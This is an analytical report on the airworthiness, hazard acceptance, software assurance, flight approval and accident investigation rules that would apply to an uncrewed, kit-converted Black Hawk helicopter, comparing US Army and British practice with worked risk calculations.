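| Assumption behind the crewed approval | What a kit changes |
|---|---|
| Pilots notice a failure and carry out the emergency procedure | Software or a distant operator has to do both |
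| Pilots can still move the controls if a computer fails | With full fly-by-wire, losing every computer means losing control |
| The gearbox and rotor wear as they do when crews fly | Software may hover for longer or correct more sharply, which changes the wear |
| Everything needed for flight is on the aircraft | The tablet, the control station and the data link become part of the system |

The Army may be able to reuse test data from the civil approval of the RUC-60's autopilot. The approval alone does not establish that the autopilot is safe for the Army's use, because civil approval of a helicopter autopilot is normally based on the assumption that a pilot can switch it off.

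NATO has airworthiness standards for uncrewed aircraft, which member states apply through their own authorities. STANAG 4671 covers fixed-wing aircraft of 150 to 20,000 kilograms. STANAG 4702 covers rotorcraft, but only up to 3,175 kilograms, and an empty Black Hawk weighs more than that. Neither standard fits a converted Black Hawk, though engineers can borrow from both. Under these standards, engineers assess the aircraft, control station and data link as one system, and they judge a crash mainly by the danger to people on the ground, because nobody is aboard. This approach works for a cargo flight but not when the helicopter is carrying a casualty.

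### From a hazard to a signature

The Pentagon uses a method called MIL-STD-882 for the hazards that remain. Revision E first appeared as the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), and AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, dates the current version to 27 September 2023. A working group reviewing the standard had identified 62 gaps in it by 2024, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association. The group planned a revision F if officials approved one, but EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, an entry in an online library of standards, still lists E as active.

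Analysts first list the hazards. For each one, they describe the condition, how it could cause an accident and the worst credible result. They then rate the severity of that result and its probability, usually over the life of one aircraft. Together, these ratings determine the risk level. The percentages below are examples from an appendix, so a programme can set others.

| Probability over the aircraft's life | Catastrophic (such as a death) | Critical (such as a permanent partial disability) | Marginal (such as lost working days) | Negligible |
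|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who has to sign for it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules as they have long stood, which AcqNotes cites for the names of the offices, the service's top acquisition executive accepts a high risk, a program executive officer accepts a serious one, and the program manager accepts medium and low ones. The Pentagon began to replace program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives" in late 2025, so that title may differ. A representative of the future users must also agree to any high or serious risk. The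 responsible official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, including people near a test flight.

### Striking a cable

In the hypothetical cargo flight, the hazard is that the helicopter strikes an undetected cable while landing. The severity is catastrophic because the crash can kill a bystander, and a single death is enough for that rating. Removing the crew lowers the number of people who might die but does not change the rating.

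The probability needs more thought. Suppose, for illustration, that one landing in 500 at unsurveyed sites has a cable in the way, and that the software fails to detect one such cable in 20 in time to avoid it. The chance of a strike is then 1/500 × 1/20, or one in 10,000 landings. Over a working life of 5,000 such landings, the chance of at least one strike is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

That chance is "frequent", so the risk is high. If the Army sends the helicopter only to surveyed sites, and one landing in 50,000 still meets a cable that the survey missed, the lifetime chance of a strike falls to about 0.5%. This is "occasional", and the risk is still high. If a soldier at the site can also stop the landing, and catches nine in ten of the cables that the software misses, the chance falls to 0.05%. This is "remote", and the risk falls to serious. To bring the risk down to medium, which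 the program manager could accept, the engineers would need to make a strike another 500 times less likely.

Two features of the method would hold even if different inputs changed the numbers. It is hard to lower the risk rating of a potentially fatal hazard enough for a lower-ranking official to accept the risk, and it should be. The result also depends heavily on the unit of exposure. An analyst who entered the chance per landing, one in 10,000, instead of the chance over the aircraft's life would call the original strike "remote" and the risk serious. A less senior official could then accept the risk, even though the helicopter would be just as dangerous.

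MIL-STD-882 also ranks the remedies for a hazard. Engineers should remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they should, in order of preference, change the design, add a protective device, add a warning, or rely on procedures and training. They could remove the cable hazard by lowering the load on a long line from above the height of any wires, so that the aircraft doesn't have to land. Better lidar would be a design change. Wire cutters, which many military helicopters carry, are a protective device, but they work best when the helicopter hits the wire at speed and would do little in a slow descent. The survey, the soldier with the stop button and the sergeant's training all rank last, because people forget or are busy elsewhere. These measures are also the cheapest and quickest to introduce, so a rushed programme is likely to rely on them.

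*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the standard for giving little detail, beyond this ranking, on what to do for each level of risk. It proposes that engineers borrow from the car industry's safety standard. EverySpec notes that if a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The thoroughness of the analysis therefore depends partly on what the Army writes into the contract.

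Crews also miss lines. The newsletter that published the Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025) also describes an MH-60M, a special operations Black Hawk, hitting a fishing line about 30 feet above the water on a planned route. A kite or balloon was probably holding the line up, and nobody saw it in time. The crew then noticed a string passing the aircraft, the crew chiefs looked out and found the line trailing behind, and the pilots landed to check the damage. An uncrewed helicopter might also have missed the line, then flown on with it. Flying on with the line is a second hazard and should be listed separately.

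### How much control the software has

Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail from how often similar bearings have failed. A software fault, however, is present in every copy and causes a failure only under certain conditions. Under MIL-STD-882, analysts therefore classify each software function by how much control it has, rather than estimating a failure rate. They combine that classification with the severity of the worst possible result to determine how much work the developers must do.

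| Control category | Meaning | Work required if the worst result is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | The software controls hazardous hardware and nobody and nothing can step in safely in time | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 2, semi-autonomous | The software has control, but there is time for an independent safeguard to step in; or an operator must act at once on what it displays | The same as category 1 |
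| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard | The same, without the analysis of the code |
| 4, influential | The software supplies safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Analyse the requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 5, no safety impact | The software has no bearing on safety | No safety-specific work |

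"Autonomous" here has yet another meaning, close to ICAO's because it depends on whether anyone can intervene. The sophistication of the software doesn't matter, so even a crude timer that releases a slung load could be in category 1.

The landing software on a converted Black Hawk could be in category 2 while a safety pilot is aboard, but the same code is in category 1 when nobody is aboard and the link is down. When a death is possible, both categories require the same full set of work. A programme might be tempted to claim category 3, and so skip the analysis of the code, by arguing that the operator has to confirm each landing and that independent safeguards also exist. The Army should be slow to accept that claim when the safeguard is a sergeant with a tablet. The driving-simulator experiment suggested that taking back control can take many seconds, which is too long for a helicopter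 on its final approach.

If the developers leave the required work unfinished, the analysts must record the software's contribution to risk at the matching level, which is high for categories 1 and 2 when a death is possible. The acquisition executive then decides whether to accept that risk, so untested software does not automatically block the aircraft.

Machine learning fits this scheme badly. An engineer can review the code that runs a neural network and still miss faults in its behaviour, because that behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers that no reviewer can interpret line by line. If Captain or MATRIX uses a classifier to assess the ground, assessors must therefore rely more on testing and less on analysing code.

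### Code that AI has written

Even a kit with no machine learning aboard may contain code written by an AI system. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, requires each part of the department to have a human review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for safety or security. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and remain fully accountable for it. They must put it through the same review and testing as human-written code, or a similarly rigorous process, and record which models and versions they used.

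For a retrofit kit, this would mean that a named engineer has to approve an AI system's edit to, for example, the rule for how many laser points count as a cable. That is sensible, but the instruction does not require the reviewer to be independent of the team that wants the change, or limit how much code one person may approve in a day. People who review plausible AI-written code are also supervising automation, and quite possibly overtrust it, as the students in the flight simulation overtrusted their aid.

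The rule probably does not yet apply to the H-60Mx, which is a research aircraft. The Department of War exempts software developed with its budgets for research, advanced technology and prototypes until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. If the Army later buys the same software for the fleet, the rule will apply, but by then it may be hard to tell which parts an AI system wrote. The programme could avoid this problem with little effort by starting the records now.

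The instruction also encourages small, frequent software releases, whereas an airworthiness release covers a stated configuration. If Near Earth changed Captain every two weeks, the Army's engineers would have to decide each time how much of the old evidence still applied. A new map colour on the tablet would require little new evidence, but a two-line change to the dust filter could cause it to remove thin wires as well, which would justify repeating every cable test.

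### Run-time assurance

Engineers can't test complex software in every situation it will meet, so they sometimes add run-time assurance, a simple monitor that can override the software. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for this design.

1. Engineers define a limit in terms of things the aircraft can measure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. Many times a second, the monitor works out whether the helicopter could still recover if the complex software made the worst possible next move.
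3. As long as the answer is yes, the complex software keeps control.
4. When the answer becomes no, a switch gives control to a simple recovery routine, for example one that stops the descent and climbs back along the path the helicopter has just flown.
5. Rules fixed in advance determine whether the complex software gets control back.

Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the recovery routine to a very high standard, and these may be small enough to make that possible. They still test the complex software, but a mistake in it need not be fatal.

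The limit has to allow for the time recovery takes. Suppose the helicopter is descending at 3 m/s, the switch takes 1 second, and the recovery routine slows the descent at 1 m/s². The helicopter drops 3 metres during the switch and 3²/(2 × 1) = 4.5 metres afterwards, a total of 7.5 metres. If the map may be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to act when a known cable is still 9.5 metres below. A larger margin would give more protection against cables, but the monitor would also abort good landings, and operators who see many needless aborts will ask for a way to turn it off.

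One accident in the Army Combat Readiness Center's newsletter suggests that a monitor works best when it can detect danger from a few simple measurements. An MC-12V, a twin-engined surveillance aeroplane, was approaching a runway at night when it began to sink at about 3,000 feet per minute from 1,500 feet above the ground. At that rate, it would hit the ground in 30 seconds. The crew spent part of that time repeatedly pressing the vertical navigation button, and noticed too late that the runway lights were rising in the windscreen. A monitor would have needed only the aircraft's height and rate of descent. The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground.

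The F-16's system relies on a stored terrain map, which does not show cables. A monitor in the hypothetical cargo flight would have had a similar problem. If the cable was missing from the lidar map, the measured distance to the nearest obstacle would have been large, and the monitor would have worked correctly until impact without intervening. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, would help with some cables, but a second monitor reading the same lidar map would not, because it would be missing the same data.

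Recovery can also be impossible. A heavy helicopter that has lost an engine may be unable to climb, so the engineers have to supply another routine for that case or admit that there is none. A monitor checks only the limits that somebody specified, so it would not flag a controlled landing in the wrong field, next to the enemy.

### What flight hours can show

Companies like to report flight hours, and hours are evidence. The rule of three shows how much. Assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5%, as with the 20 competition flights, gives the 95% upper bound:

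e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300,000, or one failure per 100,000 hours. If one failure occurs during testing, the tester needs about 474,000 hours in total to support the same bound.

The Army's most serious accidents, Class A, are those that cause a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of an aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. In fiscal 2024, its crewed aircraft had 15 such accidents in flight over 790,598 hours, or 1.90 per 100,000 hours, according to the Army Combat Readiness Center. The record low was 0.50, in fiscal 2022. Defense One (2025) gives a rate of 1.23 for the Black Hawk alone from 2020 to 2024. The table assumes the companies' hours were free of failures, which favors the companies.

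| Record or target | Failure-free hours | 95% upper bound per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| MATRIX, by April 2026 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Near Earth's autonomous flights, all aircraft | 3,000 | 100 |
| To match the Army's fiscal 2024 rate | about 158,000 | 1.90 |
| To match the Black Hawk's rate | about 244,000 | 1.23 |
| To show one per 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.00 |
| To match the Army's fiscal 2022 rate | 600,000 | 0.50 |

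So the MATRIX flight hours are compatible with a serious accident every 333 hours. MATRIX is very likely much safer than that, but its flight record is too short to show it. Ten helicopters flying 500 hours a year each would need 60 years to reach 300,000 hours, and the software would have changed greatly by then. The hours with safety pilots aboard need extra care, because a flight that a safety pilot rescued should count as a failure.

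One Class A accident per 100,000 flight hours is a realistic target. Eric Schwegler of the Army Combat Readiness Center called that rate the "gold standard" in Scripps News' *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows*. The Army had nine Class A aviation accidents in 2025 and eight in fiscal 2026 up to 29 July, though these counts may include uncrewed aircraft and accidents on the ground. Schwegler says the Army flies 700,000 to 800,000 hours a year, so nine accidents come to between 1.1 and 1.3 per 100,000 hours. The Army tied its ten-year low for Class A accidents in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. But ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks Aviation Readiness Changes as Accidents Rise* reports that the combined rate for Class A to C flight accidents, which includes much less serious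 ones, was the highest in at least ten years.

Accident rates for single types of aircraft are even noisier. Winkie (2026) estimated in *US Army attack helicopters crashing at historically high rate amid mechanical issues* that the Apache had 6.24 major crashes per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2026, based on five crashes in about 80,000 hours. With so few crashes, a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 15. The Army's Gray Eagle drone had a rate of 1.55 in fiscal 2024, lower than the crewed fleet's, but that came from a single accident, and its five-year average was 6.03. Promoters and critics of uncrewed aircraft could therefore each quote an accurate figure that supports their case.

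There is a good argument that these comparisons are unfair to the kits. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, attributes 82% of Class A accidents to human factors, according to ExecutiveGov. If software prevented even half of those, it would save many lives. But the human factors include maintenance mistakes, which caused two of the Apache accidents in fiscal 2024 and which a kit cannot prevent. The software and its operators will also introduce new failures, and the 82% figure can't be used to estimate how many.

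The rule of three also works for trials. The cable calculation assumed that the software misses one cable in 20. If the software detected every cable in time on about 60 approaches towards realistic cables, that would support a miss rate of no more than one in 20 at 95% confidence, since 3/60 is 5%. Those approaches might take a few weeks. They would cost less than 10,000 hours of cruising and provide better evidence about the hypothetical crash. They would have to include thin wires, poor light and dust in the proportions that units actually meet, which would be difficult to arrange.

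Close calls are another source of safety data, since they are much more common than crashes. An opinion piece in the same Army newsletter argues for routine analysis of flight data to find hazards before they cause accidents. The Air Force examines about 22,000 flights a month this way, while the Army cut funding for its programme in 2018, just before fielding it. A retrofit kit has to measure the distance to obstacles to fly the aircraft, so the Army could save those measurements and count how often a wire appeared on the map dangerously late.

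### Duty holders in the United Kingdom

Britain organises the same decisions around people. It changed its system after a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009 after an inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. It also concluded that modifications had helped create the danger, including the in-flight refuelling equipment, which engineers had added after the aircraft entered service.

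The Nimrod also had a safety case, a document meant to show, with evidence, that an aircraft is safe. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. They left many hazards open or unclassified. A retrofitted Black Hawk raises a similar concern because it is also a trusted old type with new equipment, and its long record is little evidence that the new equipment is safe.

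The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and introduced duty holders, named individuals personally answerable for risk to life from the flying under their command. The three levels are the delivery duty holder, typically the commander of an air station or similar unit; the operating duty holder, usually a two-star officer above that commander; and the senior duty holder, who is the head of the service. Each must make sure that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking any further precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot do this must refer the risk to a higher level or stop the flying.

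In both the American and British systems, named people accept the risk, but the systems differ in who signs and what they sign for. In the United States, an acquisition official accepts each hazard, usually as the aircraft develops, and the official's rank depends on that hazard's risk level. In Britain, an operational commander holds the combined risk from all the hazards for as long as the flying continues. Suppose a converted helicopter has 40 independent hazards like the mitigated cable strike, each with a 0.05% chance of killing somebody over the aircraft's life. An American program executive officer could accept each of the 40 as serious. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 2%, which would be rated high for a single hazard, but the matrix is applied to each hazard separately. A British duty holder is supposed to consider the total.

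A duty holder would also struggle to defend the hypothetical cargo flight. A survey, or a soldier at the site with a stop button, costs very little compared with the value of a life, so either precaution would normally be reasonably practicable outside combat. Under the American method, an official could have accepted the same risk once and left the unit to decide on precautions for each flight.

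The British arrangement has drawbacks. An officer who is personally answerable may refuse a useful flight, and in war somebody may die because the supplies did not arrive. Duty holders also change jobs every few years, seldom control the budget for a better sensor, and cannot check a company's flight software themselves. They rely on the engineers who oversee the aircraft type, who rely in turn on what the manufacturer discloses. Personal responsibility gives the officer a strong reason to ask whether the lidar can detect a thin wire in dust, but it does not replace testing the lidar in those conditions.

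## Who is in charge of a flight

Commanders decide whether a helicopter should make each flight. This decision is separate from releasing the helicopter as airworthy and signing off on its known hazards. The U.S. Army's rules for deciding on flights are in its flight regulations, AR 95-1, whose stated purpose covers "manned/unmanned aircraft operations". A standards catalogue lists the edition of 22 March 2018 as current. A converted Black Hawk can fly with or without a crew on the same day, so the rules that apply to it depend on who is aboard.

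The National Guard Bureau's *National Guard Supplement 1 to Army Regulation 95-1* (2018) adds detail for the force the Michigan sergeant belongs to. AR 95-1 takes precedence if the two conflict.

### Three steps before take-off

The Army's three steps of acceptance, briefing and approval go back to a safety message that its vice chief of staff sent in December 2004. The briefing officer goes over the plan and the risk assessment with the crew, and someone with authority over that level of risk then approves the flight. At the Guard's permanent aviation facilities, the approver depends on the risk:

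| Mission risk | Who gives final approval |
|---|---|
| Low | A designated officer, such as the facility's supervisory instructor pilot or safety officer |
| Moderate | The commander of the aviation facility |
| High | The state army aviation officer (the state's senior aviation adviser), if at least a lieutenant colonel |
| Extremely high | The first general in the chain of command |

These risk levels describe one sortie and are separate from those for the aircraft's design, so a flight can be low risk on this scale even if an official in Washington has accepted a high risk in the flight software.

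Commanders appoint briefing officers and approvers by name, for stated kinds of mission and levels of risk, so a state could require a separate appointment for uncrewed flights. An officer may sometimes brief or approve a flight and then fly it, but the National Guard Bureau forbids one officer to brief, approve and fly the same mission, so at least one other person has to look at the plan.

The briefing officer matters because a general who approves a dangerous flight may never have flown a helicopter. Evaluators from the U.S. Army's assault helicopter branch reported that aviation is the only part of the Army that requires a briefing officer to review the risk before the chain of command accepts it. They also found that units repeatedly failed to give these officers their annual refresher training. A retrofit kit could widen the gap in knowledge, because an experienced Black Hawk pilot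 who knows a great deal about icing may know very little about how a lidar filter treats a thin wire in dust.

### Command after take-off

A crewed helicopter has a pilot in command. For drones, the U.S. Army calls this role "aircraft commander", and its *Unmanned Aircraft System Commander's Guide and Aircrew Training Manual* (2014) covers the requirements. The Army has therefore accepted for years that the person in command can be on the ground, but the sergeant with the tablet lacks the qualification for that role.

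When several aircraft fly together, the Army normally also appoints an air mission commander, who can cancel a delivery or send a different helicopter. The commander of each aircraft can still refuse a landing that looks unsafe.

When nobody is aboard an aircraft, anyone should be able to stop a landing, but only the aircraft commander should be able to restart it, and only after talking to whoever stopped it. Without this rule, a soldier at the landing site could see a cable and press stop, and the operator, 70 nautical miles away, could see an apparently clear field on the tablet and send the helicopter back down.

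The landing software can also move the helicopter away from the place the approver had in mind. If the helicopter shifts 80 metres to avoid a parked truck, it may land on a spot that nobody has checked. A pilot in command makes that kind of change on their own authority. For an uncrewed flight, the approver could set a radius around the surveyed point and require the helicopter to hold and request approval before going beyond it.

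### Who may fly what

The Pentagon sorts drones into five groups, mostly by weight. Groups 1 and 2 go up to 55 pounds, and Group 3 goes up to 1,319. Anything heavier is in Group 4 or 5, depending on how high it flies. An uncrewed Black Hawk would be heavy enough for either group.

| Aircraft | Authority to fly | Medical rules | Training and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in Groups 1 and 2 | Each service decides | Minimal extra standards | Each service decides |
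| Shadow and Gray Eagle, the Guard's larger drones | Flight duty orders from the state | Annual flight medical | A personal list of required tasks, with checks by instructor operators |
| Crewed helicopters | Aviation service orders, after qualifying as a pilot | Annual flight medical | A personal list of required tasks, with annual academic and flight tests and unannounced checks |
| Uncrewed Black Hawk directed from a tablet | Not on the Guard's list | Unsettled | Unsettled |

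Pilots and operators of the larger drones also have to stay current, which means having flown the aircraft recently enough. A pilot who fails the Army's fitness standards faces suspension from flying, but a drone operator does not.

The National Guard Bureau allows only certain groups to operate its aircraft, such as pilots with current orders, qualified Army civilians, and Shadow and Gray Eagle operators. A sergeant with an hour of training on a tablet is not in any of these groups. The Michigan flights did not test this rule, because Sikorsky owned the helicopter and a safety pilot was aboard.

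The Guard's definition of an aviation crewmember includes any member of the crew "onboard or controlling an Army aircraft", and a sergeant who can order a hold, a diversion or a landing is controlling the helicopter in any ordinary sense. The sergeant never touches the controls, which gives some support to the view that he or she is a customer, much like an infantry officer who asks a crew to land behind a particular barn, and needs no more qualification than that officer does. But a pilot can refuse the officer's request, while the software that receives the sergeant's instruction can reject it only for reasons that its engineers foresaw.

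The customer argument would work if a qualified aircraft commander supervised the flight from a control station. The sergeant could then choose the destination and watch the field, while the commander accepted the plan, monitored the aircraft and dealt with emergencies. This would reduce staffing, because one commander might supervise two or three helicopters in cruise, but by less than the tablet seems to make possible.

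The Army would also need instructors for a job that nobody yet holds. When a U.S. Air Force unit acquires a type of small drone for which it has no instructor, its commander names an "initial cadre" of instructors. The unit's major command must approve them and can waive some of their training requirements. The Army could do the same for the Black Hawk with test pilots and Gray Eagle operators, who would know far more at the start than the students they certified.

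### What changed in 2025

In July 2025 Hegseth moved authority over small drones down to colonels and officers of equivalent rank. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) lets them buy, test and train with drones in Groups 1 and 2 and authorise their operation, but they cannot delegate this authority further. Hegseth also exempted these drones from airworthiness requirements, with few exceptions, and had each service set its own training rules. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025) followed in November.

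Hegseth argued that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and should be cheap and quick to replace. That is reasonable for an aircraft the weight of a suitcase. The exemptions do not cover a ten-tonne helicopter, which weighs about 400 times the Group 2 weight limit. The service secretaries still set airworthiness requirements for larger drones.

The colonels can now authorize a unit to use a particular kind of drone. This is separate from mission approval, which covers a single flight and which a lieutenant colonel could already give for a high-risk helicopter sortie in the Guard.

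The memo may still affect larger aircraft indirectly. Its point of contact was Owen West, who now leads Project Agincourt and could favour the same approach there. In the memo, Hegseth told senior officers that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". A colonel who has spent a year approving quadcopters on that principle may find the slower process for a Black Hawk hard to accept, even though the reasons for that process have not changed.

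### Passengers but no pilot

Suppose the uncrewed cargo helicopter delivers its load, and the unit at the field puts a wounded soldier aboard for the return. The return flight is then a different mission for the people approving it, even though the software may treat the casualty as a change in weight.

The Guard's rules for medical evacuation allow urgent missions to be briefed and approved in advance, so that crews can launch as soon as a call arrives. Commanders can also delegate approval of these flights to lower levels. The faster launch can save lives, and approving flights this way is tolerable because the crew can still judge the landing site and the weather on arrival. An uncrewed helicopter approved the same way would launch just as quickly, but would have no crew on board to make those judgements.

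A better precedent is the rule that any flight with a person on the hoist counts as at least moderate risk, however good the conditions. The Army could likewise treat any flight with people aboard but no pilot as at least high risk, so that a senior officer has to decide whether waiting for a crewed helicopter would be more dangerous, as it often would be for the worst casualties.

Someone should also decide on behalf of the casualty, who may be unconscious. When a police force asks to fly in a Guard helicopter without seats or restraints, the National Guard Bureau requires approval from the official responsible for those passengers. A medical officer could give that approval for a casualty. Rank gives nobody aboard command of the helicopter, so a major flying as a patient has no authority over the flight unless he or she is a qualified operator and has formally taken control.

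### Changing operators in flight

Apache helicopter crews can already control the flight path and payload of a Gray Eagle drone, according to the U.S. Army. NATO uses a five-level scale to describe this kind of shared control. At Level 4, the second crew directs the drone in flight, while the original crew keeps control of take-off and landing. This works well for a Gray Eagle, which returns to a runway. But a cargo helicopter lands where the cargo is needed, so a soldier who takes control there also becomes responsible for the landing, the most dangerous part of the flight.

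Pilots in a cockpit exchange control in three short statements. One says that the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first confirms it back. Operators in different places would need more, because the new one has not been watching. A workable sequence would be:

1. The outgoing operator reports the helicopter's position, fuel, load, destination, warnings and lost-link plan.
2. The incoming operator repeats the destination and the lost-link plan, and checks that the tablet agrees.
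3. The incoming operator accepts control, and both note the time.
4. The system stops accepting routine instructions from the first tablet.

The outgoing operator remains in charge until the third step. If the link fails halfway through, that person is still responsible for raising the alarm, even though neither operator can reach the helicopter.

The approval also has to cover the handover, because a briefing officer who has assessed one sergeant has not assessed the person who takes control by tablet at the far end. Naming both operators before take-off, and requiring the helicopter to hold or return to base if the second is unavailable, would close that gap.

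### Borrowed aircraft

An infantry sergeant may direct a helicopter that belongs to an aviation battalion. The Guard has a similar problem when its crews help another state in an emergency. The crew's home organisation briefs and approves the flights there and back. After a local briefing, the crew follows the other state's process while working for it. Exercises that involve several states use a single approval process throughout. In each case, one chain of command approves any given flight.

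The rules are stricter for flying another service's aircraft. A Guard pilot needs written authorisation from both services and cannot be aircraft commander unless the owning service specifically agrees. An unqualified pilot may fly only with an instructor at one set of controls. An uncrewed helicopter has no seat for the instructor, so the nearest equivalent would be a second control station that can override the tablet.

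The closest model for the sergeant is the Guard's arrangement for drone units outside aviation commands. The state army aviation officer works with those units' commanders on an approval process, and aviation officers help the commanders choose and train briefers and approvers. If a shared Black Hawk were handled this way, the infantry commander would decide whether the supplies are worth the trip, and the aviation commander would decide whether the helicopter can make it safely. The weak point is that the landing site might go unchecked for wires, because the infantry may assume that the aviators checked it and the aviators may assume that the people who live beside it would have reported any.

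### Civil airspace

Because a drone has no pilot aboard to look out for traffic, the U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2012-02* (2012) required a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, for drone flights outside restricted and warning areas, which are airspace set apart for hazardous activity. It made some exceptions in uncontrolled airspace. The directive is old, and the Guard makes each state army aviation officer responsible for following the current agreements between the Pentagon and the FAA.

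Under rules of this kind, a Black Hawk with a pilot aboard can cross the country like any other helicopter, but it may need a certificate to fly without one. Such certificates commonly specify where and how high the drone may fly, how it will avoid traffic and what it will do if the link fails, so the lost-link plan becomes part of the permission. A helicopter that leaves its restricted area by the shortest route home could be following its programming and still be flying where it isn't permitted.

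The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation, also prohibits military and other state aircraft from flying over another country's territory without its permission. The US Army's headquarters in Europe, USAREUR, requires commanders to report any deviation from the host nation's rules.

### How Britain authorises a flight

In Britain, an authorising officer, usually an experienced aviator, gives an aircraft commander authority to fly a particular aircraft on a particular task, and the commander signs to accept. The authorising officer therefore does much of what the Americans divide between a briefing officer and a final approver. Some experienced British aviators may authorise their own flights, whereas the American Guard requires a second person.

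The British system makes it less likely that two officers will each assume the other has raised a difficult question, while the American system is better at catching a mistake by a single confident expert. The American system may suit an uncrewed Black Hawk better, because few people are yet expert in both helicopters and their autonomy software, and two reviewers can have more of the needed expertise than one.

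Britain also regulates military drones by risk, using open, specific and certified categories. It treats certified drones much like crewed aircraft, and a ten-tonne helicopter would almost certainly fall into that category. A briefly trained sergeant would therefore probably find it no easier to qualify as its aircraft commander in Britain than in the United States.

### Duties on the hypothetical cargo flight

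The hypothetical flight could satisfy the American rules if a qualified aircraft commander supervised it from a control station. The Army already records the briefing and the approval on DA Form 5484, and it would be wise to require the tablet and control-station logs as well.

| Person | Decision | Information needed | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the flight** | | | |
| Commander of the unit that needs supplies | Ask for the flight | Urgency, other ways to deliver | Mission request |
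| Aviation commander | Accept the mission and assign a helicopter | Limits in the airworthiness release, state of the aircraft, available operators | Mission schedule |
| State army aviation officer | Allow use of the landing site | Landowner's consent, safety survey | Survey form and written consent |
| Aircraft commander | Accept the plan | Load weight, weather, fuel, route, airspace permission, lost-link rule | Risk assessment |
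| Briefing officer | Send the plan forward or back | Gaps in the survey, what the sergeant has learned | Entry on DA Form 5484 |
| Final approver | Accept the mission's risk | Risk level, what remains unknown | Approval on DA Form 5484 |
| **During the flight** | | | |
| Sergeant with the tablet | Choose the spot within the approved area, or abort | Map, camera picture, warnings | Tablet log |
| Soldier at the site | Stop the landing | A direct view of the ground and any wires | Button press, radio call |
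| Aircraft commander | Continue, hold, divert or resume after a stop | Aircraft status, reports from the site | Control-station log |
| Mission commander | Cancel the delivery or send another aircraft | Enemy activity, changing priorities | Operations log |

The hypothetical flight falls short most clearly because its landing site was not surveyed. For temporary landing areas off military land, the National Guard Bureau requires the landowner's written approval and a safety survey before the state army aviation officer authorises their use. This rule covers training in the United States, and a unit under fire could not always follow it. Even then, an approver can knowingly accept a landing at an unsurveyed field because the supplies are urgent, and record that decision and the reason on the form.

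If the form in this case has only a risk level and a signature, nobody can later tell whether the approver weighed the missing survey or never heard about it. Guard approvers may also approve a flight by voice and note it on the form afterwards. This is practical when time is short, but a one-line note written after take-off is unlikely to mention a cable that nobody had thought to look for.

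## What follows a crash: investigation, discipline and compensation

If the hypothetical cargo flight kills a bystander, the approval form and its one-line note become evidence. The Army would normally run two investigations, one to prevent future crashes and another that can support discipline and claims. Both would use the same wreckage and data, but witnesses would speak to the two sets of investigators on different terms.

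### Two investigations

A safety investigation exists only to prevent another accident. Its board may need an operator to admit, for example, that they were answering a radio when a warning appeared, and few people would say that to someone who could end their career. Pentagon rules therefore let safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality. The armed forces may not then use a witness's statement to discipline that witness or to decide who pays. This protection, known as privilege, also covers the board's own analysis.

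The safety board gives the legal investigation factual material, such as recordings and maintenance records, but keeps the confidential statements, so the legal investigation has to question the witnesses again. The investigating officer tells anyone suspected of an offence that they have the right to stay silent, and can recommend disciplinary action. In United States v. Weber Aircraft (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold statements that a pilot and others had given to its safety investigators. The pilot had been injured in an ejection and had sued the makers of his equipment, who wanted the statements.

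The drawback of this arrangement is that outsiders may never learn what the board concluded. After an Army Lakota crashed in March 2024, Task & Purpose obtained the safety investigation, but officials had removed the analysis of specific causes and any discussion of what the pilots might have done to keep control. They left in a note that one of the people aboard had not fastened her seat belt.

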